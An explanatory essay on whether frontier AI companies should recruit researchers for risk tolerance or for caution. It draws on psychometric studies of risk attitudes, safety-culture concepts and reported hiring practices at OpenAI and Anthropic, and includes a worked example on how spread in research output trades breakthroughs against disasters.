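# Should AI developers recruit for risk tolerance or for caution?

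## What does it mean to recruit for risk tolerance or for caution?

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software and carry out long tasks on instruction. The main companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Few still look like start-ups. Google DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest technology companies. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions that SpaceX owns xAI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*.

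They have also been hiring very fast. Anthropic grew from fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 2026, according to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on CNN. At least four in five of its employees therefore joined within about 21 months. OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees during 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which carried a Financial Times story that Reuters could not verify. Many of these recruits sell or install products, but the dispute over risk-takers mostly concerns the smaller group of researchers and engineers who design, train and test the models.

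That group has unusual power. *Researchers united*, an essay from the American think tank Brookings, repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The guess is anecdotal, and the essay adds that the number has grown, but such people are scarce enough to have leverage over their employers. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse and got him back. Their everyday judgements also affect outsiders. A researcher who decides that a worrying test result can wait until after the launch is deciding for users and bystanders, who have no say in whom the company hires.

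People who debate this question tend to picture two types of candidate. The risk-taker would rather fail at something large than succeed at something small. The cautious achiever has a strong record on well-defined tasks and prefers projects that are likely to succeed. Nobody appears to have measured the effects of favouring either type inside an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from other sciences, personnel psychology and hazardous industries. Applying that evidence requires distinguishing between the different meanings of "risk".

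### Whose risk?

Academics do not agree on what "risk" means either. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) notes that economists usually mean the variance of monetary outcomes, while psychologists and clinicians often mean behaviour that may do harm. Somebody who praises "risk-takers" in AI may mean people who pursue long-shot research projects, which are risky in the economists' sense, while a critic who hears the phrase may think of drunk drivers, who take risks in the clinicians' sense.

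Risks differ in who bears the loss. Personal risk is risk to one's own money, career or reputation. Research risk is the chance that a project yields nothing, and the employer bears most of that loss. Third-party risk is the risk of harm to people who did not choose to bear it. The loss from a failed research project is ordinarily limited to some wasted months and a large computing bill at worst, while harm to third parties has no such limit. One project can carry both risks. A team that trains a model to break into computers, in order to study the danger, may learn nothing and may also lose control of the model.

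People often conflate these traits with another, acting without asking permission. OpenAI's head recruiter praised it in July 2025, describing a culture of doers in OpenAI's *Joaquin at the Forum*: "There's no sitting around asking for permission." This trait concerns who authorises an action, not how dangerous the action is. An engineer who repairs a broken test on a Sunday without telling anyone endangers nobody, while a team can release a hazardous model with every required approval. Acting without permission can even favour safety, as when someone halts a training run on her own authority.

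Suppose one candidate leaves a permanent university post for a company that may not last, then spends a year there on an idea that most colleagues expect to fail. When her manager wants to ship a model before the team has finished testing it, she refuses. She takes risks with her own career and her employer's computing budget, but she is careful about risks to the public. A second candidate has never left a secure job and picks only projects that will work. When his manager makes the same request, he approves the release because arguing might hurt his chances of promotion. He fits the description of a cautious achiever, but he has exposed the public to a model that was not fully tested.

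The caution that matters to outsiders is a readiness to check, delay, object or stop when others could come to harm. Fear of personal failure is different and can discourage this kind of caution, because objecting often threatens a person's career. "Risk-taker" and "cautious achiever" are not opposites, and a recruiter who asks for either one still doesn't know how the person will treat risks to third parties.

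### Is risk tolerance one trait?

The two candidates show that the combinations are possible, though perhaps rare. If boldness is a single disposition that affects everything a person does, then a company that recruits people who take risks with their own careers will, on average, get people who are also more willing to put others at risk.

In the largest single test of this, Frey and colleagues had 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, in Basel and Berlin, each spend a day completing 39 measures. Twenty-two came from questionnaires ("Are you generally a risk-taking person?"). Nine came from behavioural tasks, mostly played for money, such as pumping up a virtual balloon that may burst. Eight recorded how often people did risky things in real life, such as smoking or gambling.

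Scores on the questionnaires were almost unrelated to scores on the behavioural tasks. The average correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scores on different tasks were also barely correlated (0.08), while scores on different questionnaires were somewhat more correlated (0.20). The correlations were weak partly because the tasks gave inconsistent results, but the gap between questionnaires and tasks remained after a correction for measurement error.

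Frey and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that splits the variation in each measure between one general factor, which they call *R*, and several specific ones. *R* accounted for 61% of the variation that the model could explain, and it was stable over time. Among 109 people who repeated all the measures six months later, the two sets of *R* scores correlated at 0.85. But the model explained only 31% of the total variation, so *R* accounts for about 19% of the total, and for little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. There were separate factors for health, money, recreation, impulsiveness, traffic, lotteries and, relevant to recruitment, risk-taking at work. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, published in January 2025, covered 358 measures and found the same difference in stability, with self-reports fairly stable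 over time and behavioural tasks much less so.

Among the 297 participants with personality scores, those with higher *R* tended to be more open and extraverted, and less conscientious and agreeable. These correlations were weak, but they suggest that a company that hired for general boldness by selecting on *R* alone would end up with slightly less conscientious staff.

Fifteen years earlier, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, had argued that risk-taking is mainly specific to particular areas of life. They gave 560 students at Ohio State University a questionnaire about finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics (such as cheating on an exam) and social life (such as openly disagreeing with a boss in front of coworkers). A month later, 121 of the students came back. Weber and colleagues called a person risk-seeking in an area if their score was more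 than one standard deviation above the mean, and risk-averse if it was more than one below. Of the 116 people they could classify, nobody was risk-averse in all five areas and only four were risk-seeking in all five.

This is weaker evidence against a general trait than it seems. Each extreme group held only about 15% of the students. If the five tendencies were independent, an all-round risk-seeker would turn up about once in every hundred samples of this size, and this sample had four. Independence would also produce around thirty people who were bold in one area and timid in another, but the published tally allows for at most two. The researchers picked these students to span the range of total scores, which may account for part of the consistency. The numbers fit well with a modest general factor plus a good deal that is specific to each area, which is also what Frey and colleagues concluded.

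A later round with 357 new students and a revised questionnaire provides better evidence that people's willingness to take risks differs by area. Willingness to take ethical risks correlated strongly with willingness to take health and safety risks (0.61), while social risk-taking was nearly unrelated to either (0.04 and 0.06). Those last two correlations were both a little above 0.3 in the first version of the questionnaire, so the choice of items clearly matters, and one should not rely too heavily on the near-zero values.

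If the separation is real, it helps a company that wants caution. An objector takes a social risk when she tells a meeting that the launch should wait, so a company that screened out everyone with an appetite for social risk would lose the people most likely to speak up. The revised questionnaire suggests that people who are happy to argue but unwilling to cut corners are not extremely rare, so recruiters could look for them.

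### Liking danger and not seeing it

Weber and colleagues made a further distinction that may matter more for hiring than the count of traits. They modelled a person's liking for a risky option X as

Preference(X) = a × Expected benefit(X) + b × Perceived risk(X) + c

The coefficient *b* is the person's attitude to the risk they perceive. It is negative for someone who dislikes danger and positive for someone attracted to it. Two people with the same *b* will behave quite differently if only one of them thinks the option is safe.

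The researchers estimated these numbers for each student from ratings of how risky and how rewarding each activity seemed. Of the 116 students, 99 were averse to perceived risk in all or most of the five areas of life, and none were drawn to it in all five. The students who looked like risk-takers had mostly judged the activities to be less dangerous, or more rewarding, than the others had. Weber and colleagues cite similar earlier work on entrepreneurs, which found that founders of firms were more optimistic about the odds than other managers but had no special liking for risk.

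At an AI company, then, a researcher who pushes for an early release may dislike danger as much as anybody and simply believe that the model is safe. In that case he and his colleagues disagree about a fact, and test results could settle the disagreement. If he enjoys the danger, test results will not help much. The study cannot show the direction of causation, though. People may also play down the risks of things they already want to do, and a researcher who has spent a year on a model has a strong reason to want it released.

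The participants were students and young adults, and nearly all the questions put the respondent's own money, body or good name at stake. The ethical items do involve harm to others, but the harm is small and the acts are plainly wrong, which a launch decision usually isn't. The nearest hint about how people treat risks to others is a finding by MacCrimmon and Wehrung, reported by Weber and colleagues, that managers seem to have different attitudes to risk when they decide about company money and about their own. I doubt that a person's record of private gambles predicts much about how they handle risks to other people, but there is little direct evidence.

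### Who gets picked, who applies, and what the job does

There are three ways a frontier AI company can end up with staff who are bold and impatient with checks, and only one of them involves the interview. An outsider who notices these traits therefore can't assume that the interviewers are responsible.

Selection is the company's choice among applicants. Self-selection is the sorting that happens because people decide for themselves whether to apply, accept, stay or leave. It can greatly change who works at a company even when the company has no preference. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified engineers, of whom 300 are especially careful about third-party risk. All 700 of the others apply, but only 100 of the careful ones do, because the other 200 disapprove of the work. If the company then hires 80 applicants at random, on average ten of them, or 12.5%, will be careful, compared with 30%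 of all the qualified engineers.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tells engineers that frontier work is irresponsible because nobody can know where the precipice is. It also considers the argument that worried people should join so that someone inside can sound the alarm, but doubts this would work, partly because junior staff lack access. Any engineer the post persuades drops out before meeting a recruiter. Meanwhile, the OpenAI recruiter was telling his audience that people want to work with "like-minded people" who jump into the unknown, which attracts some listeners and deters others.

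The job also affects people after they arrive, through deadlines, colleagues' habits and money. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the company's personnel costs above $100,000 per person per month. Tiền Phong reports estimates from the tracking firm Hill.com that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96%, held stock worth more than $1 million after the share sale. Hill.com's chief executive said that very few people leave, because they know what they would give up. An employee in that position may be as brave as on the day she was hired, but objecting to a launch now puts far more of her own money at risk. Wealth could also make objecting easier, since someone with a million dollars in the bank can afford to resign, but staff could sell at most 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

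Engineers in hazardous industries use the term "safety culture" for much of what a workplace adds or takes away. It means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats hazards when safety competes with speed. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident and developed it in a 1991 report, according to the IAEA (1998). IAEA's *Culture for safety* repeats the agency's formal definition of safety culture as an assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. The leaflet also separates visible behaviour, "the way we do things around here", from the shared assumptions beneath it, which an investigator has to infer.

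The definition covers organisations as well as individuals, so recruitment can supply only part of a safety culture. The remedy also depends on why a company lacks caution. If its interviewers reject careful people, it can change its questions, but that won't help if careful people never apply. And if the job makes people less cautious, a company could hire the most careful researchers in the field and still release systems too early.

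## How do frontier AI companies choose their researchers?

A company controls its interviews more directly than it controls who applies. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell applicants much about how they hire, but these accounts are partly advertising. They show which traits the companies want applicants to associate with them, but not how much weight interviewers give each trait or how many people fail at each stage. Most of the evidence about real interviews comes from anonymous candidates, former employees and executives speaking in public.

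Recruiters also tend to talk about everyone the company hires, and only a small share of openings are for researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They warn that one listing for a research engineer might produce ten hires or none. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, also tells applicants that the company's engineers do lots of research, its researchers do lots of engineering, and all its papers have engineers among their authors. Anthropic's 12% therefore probably understates how many of its new recruits will work on research.

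### From application to offer at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes a five-step process. Recruiters typically take a week to review an application. If they see a possible fit, the candidate talks to a recruiter or the hiring manager about past work, motivations and goals. The candidate then completes one or more skills assessments, which vary by team and may include pair programming, a take-home project or a technical test. Those who pass typically have four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people, over one or two days. They should hear the decision within a week, and the recruiter may ask for references.

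Companies approach many candidates before they apply. OpenAI employs "sourcers", who find promising people, persuade them to interview and guide them through the first call and the technical screen. A recruiter then handles the final interviews and the offer. Sarah Warkov, a sourcer for the robotics team, described the work in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) and said she reviews more than 1,000 applicants a month. Spending five minutes on each would take over 80 hours, or about half her working time, so a trait that is hard to spot quickly on a résumé is unlikely to count at this stage.

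None of the five steps is an interview about values, although OpenAI says it looks for "alignment with our mission and values", collaboration, clear communication and openness to feedback. It also says it wants people who are passionate about building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). The final interviews focus on the candidate's area of expertise, so the early call about motivations is the most obvious place for values to come up.

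The guide's only criterion for careful work is "good test coverage", which means that the candidate has written automatic checks for most of what the program does. OpenAI generally looks for this in engineering interviews, along with well-designed solutions, high-quality code and optimal performance. An engineer who writes such tests will catch many errors before they reach users. She may still keep quiet when her manager wants to launch a dangerous model, because speaking up takes a different kind of caution.

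OpenAI also describes itself as "not credential-driven". It wants established experts, but also people with "high potential", which it defines as a demonstrated ability to get up to speed quickly in a new field and produce results. This criterion tests learning speed, so a cautious achiever could meet it. It may still favour those who tolerate personal risk, because people usually demonstrate this ability by leaving a field where they were already doing well.

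### "Doers who do things"

In July 2025, about five weeks after becoming OpenAI's head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela told an audience of about 11,000 what his team looks for (OpenAI, *Careers at the Frontier*, 2025). He knew the case for caution well, having previously led the company's Preparedness team, which tests whether models could help cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone create a new bioweapon.

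He summed up the ideal recruits as "doers who do things". The company wants "owners", who have solved whole problems on their own initiative and are comfortable in messy, changing situations. It also wants builders who can start from scratch with few resources, and explorers who challenge the status quo. He also listed motivation, excellence, a low ego and a readiness to help colleagues with their work.

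Some of these traits clearly favour people who can tolerate research risk. But Quiñonero Candela defined excellence as a repeated record of significant achievements, which is what a cautious achiever can offer. OpenAI is asking for people who repeatedly succeed at work that had no set procedure. Someone who had pursued five risky ideas and failed at all of them would meet the explorer criterion but not the excellence criterion.

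His advice to candidates included the nearest thing to an explicit request for risk tolerance. He suggested they show their curiosity by describing a time when they did something that "in retrospect seemed crazy". He also told them that interviewers care less about a correct answer than about whether candidates can explain their reasoning and would have got there with more time. Both pieces of advice favor people who attempt hard things in front of others. The risks are to the candidate's own time and reputation, or to a project, because nobody trying to get a job would choose a story in which bystanders got hurt.

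OpenAI also uses "fear" in a fairly specific sense, to mean fear of personal failure. Quiñonero Candela said that people there want to jump into the unknown but are afraid, and that fear is easier to bear with other people. His example was his own three-month internship, when he returned to programming after 15 years away and was terrified. The host, Natalie Cone, added that OpenAI's people are very afraid "but we do it anyways". In the second talk, she spoke of trying things nobody has done before and perhaps failing in front of a lot of people. A company that helps its staff overcome this kind of fear may even get more objections to unsafe launches.

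Quiñonero Candela argued that OpenAI needs adaptable people who act on their own initiative, because it is building a technology that will change the world and no blueprint exists for building it or deploying it responsibly. He wanted a culture of "fearlessness and responsibility" because, in his view, only a shared culture can hold such people together in a large organisation.

The first half of this argument could support the opposite conclusion. If nobody knows how to deploy the technology responsibly, people who act alone will sometimes make mistakes that a second opinion would have caught, so the company might want more checks. He could reply that goals at OpenAI keep changing, as he has said, so a rule written for the last model may not fit the next one. That is a good reason to let staff depart from a rule that no longer makes sense, but a weaker reason to let one person decide alone.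 His list of traits also has no separate entry for knowing when to stop and ask.

Warkov came closer to asking for caution. She said OpenAI wants people to be "concerned about the safety of what we're building" and called safety "a huge thing" that recruiters look for when they speak to people. This suggests that the company doesn't recruit only for speed.

In a résumé, though, she looks for initiative in ambiguous situations and for measurable results, such as a better rate of converting new users, millions saved in storage costs or a multimillion-dollar deal. She remembered one candidate who had taught themselves to write software for Google's smart glasses within a few months and shipped a working prototype. An engineer who had persuaded her team to cancel a dangerous launch would struggle to present that as a measurable result, because the harm never happened and nobody can put a figure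 on it. Careful people with measurable achievements will still get through, but caution itself counts for little at this stage, even if the recruiter values it and asks about it later.

Her colleague Red Avila, who had recruited for OpenAI for more than five years, said that its happiest and most effective employees think like builders, owners and partners. In his view, it matters that people are scrappy, adaptable and motivated by the mission, not that they have a perfect reputation or are good at "being a perfect employee". This is about as close as an OpenAI recruiter comes to rejecting cautious achievers, but not requiring a spotless record is very different from preferring people who are careless with other people's safety.

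### Betting on unusual candidates

A company can take a risk in hiring someone who is personally risk-averse. AI companies are proud of hiring people with unusual backgrounds, and a company that boasts of taking chances in its hiring can sound as if it wants risk-takers.

OpenAI's residency programme has brought in researchers from physics, biochemistry and other fields to work on AI, Quiñonero Candela said in the July talk. Cone added that one resident had been a professional poker player. Warkov finds candidates on the website that records the results of Rubik's Cube competitions, since a lot of smart people win them. He also recommended software that searches for people who lack a polished professional profile but have written papers, posted code or contributed to online forums.

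Anthropic says about half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning. About half have PhDs, while "plenty" never went to college. It advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or a contribution to open-source software at the top of the résumé. The staff figures are self-reported, but they describe people the company hired, so they are better evidence of its practice than a list of desirable traits.

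In all these cases the employer takes most of the risk. If a biochemist turns out to have no talent for training models, OpenAI loses the salary it paid her and some of her colleagues' time, and she may herself be very careful. Even the poker player's case is ambiguous, because a professional has to judge odds well and fold most weak hands, and someone who plays for the thrill is likely to go broke. In Weber and colleagues' model, he may perceive risks more accurately than other people without liking them any more.

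The policy could still affect the mix of temperaments through self-selection. A physicist who leaves her field puts her career at risk, so being open to outsiders probably brings in somewhat more people who tolerate personal risk. The effect on tolerance for third-party risk could go either way. Outsiders may lack the habits of AI researchers who have seen models misbehave, but they may also come from laboratories with stricter safety rules.

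### What Anthropic says it values

The first of seven principles on Anthropic's careers page is to act for the global good. Under it, the company says it is "willing to be very bold" in making sure its technology benefits the world. This describes how the company intends to act and does not mention candidates, but applicants read it as they decide whether they would fit in.

The boldness matters because a bold action by an AI developer can harm outsiders. When OpenAI's recruiters praise people who jump into the unknown, they mostly have in mind people who risk embarrassing themselves. On a literal reading, then, it is the company better known for caution whose stated values allow for risk to third parties. A more charitable reading is that boldness includes costly restraint, such as holding back a profitable model. The text supports both readings, so two employees on opposite sides of a launch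 decision could each cite it.

Other principles on the list encourage caution. Staff should "hold light and shade", which means keeping in mind AI's unprecedented risks and benefits. The company also wants to start a race to the top, in which developers compete to make the safest and most secure systems. People who see only benefits would be a poor fit, as would people who think nobody should build these systems.

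Anthropic sounds more conservative than OpenAI about research risk. It tells employees to "do the simple thing that works", to improve the simplest solution step by step, and not to invent a spaceship when they need a bicycle. Quiñonero Candela told candidates that OpenAI was building a rocket and they should get on it. The difference is partly one of style, since a very ambitious project can use simple methods. But a researcher who loves elaborate long shots would find OpenAI's account of itself more encouraging.

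The two companies have much more similar attitudes to acting without permission. Anthropic says that if something urgently needs doing, "the right person to do it is probably you!" The same paragraph also asks people to be thoughtful about their actions and avoid harm. Still, an engineer who likes to act first and report later could be comfortable at either company.

Anthropic's formal hiring process resembles OpenAI's. Anthropic interviews candidates by video call. Technical candidates write code live in shared online tools and may look things up. Interviewers also ask them about their experience and what motivates them. Interviews for other roles are conversations about how candidates think through problems and what draws them to the work. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after 12 months, or sooner if their experience or skills have changed significantly.

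The coding test may measure a shrinking part of the job. Basu reports in *Inside IPO-bound Anthropic* that, according to the company's filing for its share sale, Anthropic's model Claude contributed 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and its engineers increasingly directed and reviewed this output instead of writing programs themselves. Engineers who mostly review code need the patience to read the thousandth change as closely as the first. This form of caution has direct commercial value, and a company could test for it by giving candidates machine-written code with a hidden fault.

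### The culture interview

Anthropic's best-known interview is its culture interview, which its careers page doesn't mention by name. Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people familiar with the process, has the most detailed account. All candidates go through the interview, and a nominated employee conducts it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said that the company suggests questions to interviewers without fully scripting them, which may explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

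Anthropic's culture interview is probably as old as the company, and the stock question probably came later, by 2025 at the latest. Two former employees told Axios that the question was not previously part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, indicate that candidates were getting it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a video from about two years before the Axios report that the company had held a culture interview "since day one". Her remark was about the interview, not the stock question, so it is consistent with the other accounts. If interviewers improvise, the question may have no exact starting date.

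If a candidate answers the stock question honestly, she reveals how she would feel about losing her own money for the sake of other people's safety, which is a narrower matter than caution. In the scenario, the company has already decided to stop, so she doesn't have to notice the danger, argue for a halt or defy a manager who wants to continue. Anthropic has good reason to want to know how she would feel about the loss, because employees who would resent it have a motive to oppose a halt. But someone could accept the loss because she is already rich or has never cared much about money, and still be careless with a dangerous model.

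The question about a moral quandary is more promising because it concerns something the candidate did. A candidate who once delayed a product over a safety fault could describe that here. But most moral quandaries at work don't involve danger, so an interviewer interested in third-party risk would probably have to ask for an example that does.

One candidate's account hints at how interviewers judge the answers. In a Blind post quoted by Axios, the candidate described telling the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* cautions that the account is unverified, and a candidate's impression of an interviewer's reaction is weak evidence. A cautious person could also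 give this answer, since someone can support a shutdown and still be unhappy to lose their savings. Interviewers who mark it down might therefore reject honest people who would have behaved well.

Axios gives two cases in which Anthropic accepted a possible loss of the kind the question describes. The company refused the American military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for hacking and cyber defence, because of safety concerns. But Axios doubts that either decision reduced revenue overall, since Anthropic's app reached the top of the American download charts after the dispute with the military.

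The share sale gave Anthropic an occasion to tell investors about such sacrifices. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, states that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A halt that cost shareholders money would be consistent with this. But the newsletter writer thezvi, who went through the filing closely, judged that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not unilaterally slow frontier AI development. If he is right, interviewers ask candidates to accept a sacrifice that the company hesitates to advertise to its investors. The two audiences explain some of the difference,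 but a candidate shouldn't take the interview question as a forecast of what the company will do.

### Turning down talented people

On 13 November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive Dario Amodei discussed hiring with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. The Indian Express' *Don’t apply to Anthropic if you’re only ‘technically talented’* quotes him as saying that Anthropic is "very disciplined about turning down people who are deeply technically talented". Gomez's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* reports that he confirmed that every hire goes through a culture interview and estimated that he spends 40 to 50 percent of his time on talent and culture.

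Amodei said the company doesn't want jerks, people who try to steal the show and don't work well with others, or people who "aren't oriented towards the public benefit". Hindustan Times, which relays Business Insider's report of the talk, counts four faults in these remarks. Only the last, a lack of commitment to the public good, concerns people outside the company. If most of the brilliant people Anthropic rejected were unpleasant, the policy makes the office more pleasant but is no evidence of how the company selects for safety. None of these reports gives the number of rejections or the reasons for them.

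Anthropic's claim to select for character has some credibility because rejecting able engineers hurts a company when competition for them is as intense as Anthropic told investors it is. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic has more than 600 open roles and pays its staff software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000. Amodei called the policy painful in the short run. But he was speaking at an event hosted by one of the lead banks in Anthropic's share offering, when a reputation for discipline was worth a lot of money to the company. His remarks are good evidence that Anthropic wants to be seen as selective about character, but only moderate evidence that it is.

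Screening for pleasant teamwork could work against caution. An engineer who holds up a launch annoys colleagues who have worked on it for months, and some will say she doesn't work well with others or wants attention. An interviewer who hears about this when she applies for her next job has to decide whether she was difficult or right. Anthropic asks its staff to assume good intentions "even in disagreement", and in its filing, as quoted by Basu, it promises a workplace where "the best argument wins, not the loudest voice or the most senior title". If interviewers apply that standard, a candidate who argued politely against her boss should do well, but someone who had a correct suspicion and couldn't yet argue for it convincingly would do worse.

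### Stated preferences by kind of risk

These findings can't be extended to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI without separate evidence. All three do their AI work inside larger companies, so practices older than the current models may strongly influence their hiring. Denain and Hutcheson found nine openings for robotics work at Google DeepMind and 27 at xAI for people to produce or label training data, a task that rivals tend to outsource or advertise less. These counts show what work the companies want done, but not whether their interviewers prefer bold or careful candidates.

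For OpenAI and Anthropic, the following table separates the preferences they state from the evidence of what recruiters and interviewers do.

| Kind of risk or caution | What OpenAI says it seeks | What Anthropic says it seeks | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | People who act despite a fear of failing and don't get hung up on titles | People who put the mission first | Candidates report the stock-to-zero question at Anthropic (Axios); nobody has published how interviewers score it |
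| Research risk | Explorers who are comfortable without a set procedure and have a repeated record of achievement | People who choose the simplest method that works | OpenAI's head of recruiting advises candidates to describe something that seemed crazy in retrospect (OpenAI) |
| Third-party risk | People concerned about the safety of what the company builds | People who weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits, in a company that calls itself willing to be "very bold" | Candidates report questions about safety trade-offs and a past moral quandary at Anthropic (Axios); an OpenAI sourcer says that recruiters look for concern about safety (OpenAI) |
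| Acting without permission | "Doers" with autonomy | People who do what is urgent themselves, while taking care to avoid harm | An OpenAI sourcer looks for initiative in ambiguous situations on résumés (OpenAI) |

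## Do risk-takers produce better research?

OpenAI's preference for explorers makes sense if they discover more than their careful colleagues. Supporters of hiring them usually concede that bold researchers fail more often, but argue that a failed project does little harm, while one success can be more valuable than everything else a laboratory does.

### Why variance may be worth buying

Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that an AI researcher's career depends on their best five works, not their average. Someone can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. He also thinks weakness in other parts of the job hardly matters, and says he knows a top researcher who probably couldn't pass a basic coding interview. He considers interviews especially useless in AI research because they punish mistakes severely and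 miss exceptional value.

Wei contrasts research with football, where one mistake by a defender can lose the match. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni drew a similar distinction in April 2023 in his newsletter, Experimental History. In what he calls a weak-link problem, the result depends on the worst component. Food safety is an example, so inspectors rightly concentrate on removing the most dangerous food rather than making the safest food safer. In a strong-link problem, the result depends on the best component, and the bad ones barely matter. Mastroianni puts science in this group because good theories tend to survive and scientists eventually drop the bad ones.

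If he is right, a filter against weak research does damage whenever it also stops some of the best. He quotes Peter Higgs, who won the 2013 Nobel Prize in physics and said he wouldn't get an academic job today because nobody would think him productive enough. He also quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought a modern committee would have labelled Frederick Sanger unproductive. Sanger won two Nobel Prizes but published little of importance between 1952 and 1967.

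These stories all come from scientists who succeeded, though. Journalists rarely interview the scientist who spent fifteen years on an idea that failed. The stories show that a demand for steady output can exclude great scientists, but they don't show how many unsuccessful ones an employer would have to hire to get them.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a company could score each researcher's contribution on a single scale. Careful hires average 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Bold hires average slightly lower, at −0.2, but their standard deviation is 1.3. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve. A score above +3 counts as a breakthrough, and a score below −3 counts as a disaster.

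| | Careful hires | Bold hires |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | −0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.3 |
| Share above +3 | 0.14% | 0.69% |
| Share below −3 | 0.14% | 1.6% |
| Expected best of 100 hires | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Expected worst of 100 hires | −2.5 | −3.5 |

Only 44% of the bold hires reach the careful group's average, but they produce five times as many breakthroughs. The breakthrough threshold of +3 is 3.2 above the bold hires' mean. With a standard deviation of 1.3, that is about 2.46 standard deviations, and 0.69% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. For careful hires, the same threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean.

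If only its best researcher's contribution counts, the company should prefer bold people even if it hires only three. If it hires two, a careful pair is very slightly better.

The wider spread also produces over eleven times as many disasters. For every 1,000 people it hires, a company that chooses bold candidates gets five to six extra breakthroughs and about 14 extra disasters. If we ignore the results in between, choosing bold candidates is worthwhile only when a disaster does less than about 40% as much harm as a breakthrough does good.

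An AI company loses far less from a month wasted on a failed experiment than it earns from a better training method, so that risk is easily worth taking. The gains may not justify risking serious harm to outsiders. Because the company keeps much of the profit from a breakthrough while other people bear most of the harm, it will hire people who take more risks than the public would like, even if it calculates its own interests correctly.

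The result depends heavily on the assumed spread, which nobody has measured. If the bold group's standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 1.3, it would produce only about a third more breakthroughs and still have four times as many disasters. The example also puts failed research and harm to others on one scale, as if the same trait caused both. The questionnaire studies give some reason to doubt that.

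Checks can also stop a bad result before it reaches anyone. A review that caught about 91% of the bold group's disasters would lower its disaster rate to that of a careful group with no review. Catching that many would be hard, and the review would work only if the bold researchers submitted to it.

Wei says that fields like his have "very little downside". That is a fair description of an experiment that fails, but someone deciding whether to release a model faces a larger downside, like the football defender Wei describes.

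One reader of Experimental History objected that publication is a weak-link problem, because Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism had catastrophic effects. A reply distinguished understanding the world from making sure people believe the right things. That distinction may work for a university, but a company that wrongly concludes its model is safe will act on the mistake itself.

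### Do bold projects pay?

The example assumes that bold work has more variable results, and there is good evidence for this in published science. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used almost 6.5 million biomedical abstracts and the chemicals librarians had listed for each. They counted two chemicals in the same paper as a link. Repeating a published link was a conservative choice, linking two known chemicals for the first time was bolder, and introducing a chemical new to the literature was the boldest.

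Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares barely changed, even though the number of untried links for every known one grew from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Most of the untried links were surely worthless, but Foster and colleagues concluded that scientists weren't taking full advantage of the new possibilities.

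Among published papers, the bolder ones were cited more on average. Papers with only repeated links averaged 8.38 citations, compared with 11.00 for papers with a new link and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. Citations also varied more for the rarer types of work, as the variance argument requires.

Failed projects usually leave no paper, however, so these averages overstate the expected reward of bold work. Foster and colleagues therefore calculated how often a bold project would have to succeed to match a conservative project's expected citations. Papers from conservative projects average 8.38 citations and papers reporting a new link average 11.00, so a project that looks for a new link would have to succeed 76% as often as a conservative one. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. The researchers thought bold projects probably succeed less often than this, and concluded that the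 extra citations don't compensate a scientist for the extra risk.

This conclusion depends on a guess about failure rates, which the data could not show. It also considers only what is best for one scientist who wants citations. An employer with several hundred researchers can tolerate many failures, because it benefits from whichever projects succeed, and a breakthrough may be worth much more to it than a few additional citations suggest. So a company can benefit from bold research even when it is a bad choice for the scientist doing it.

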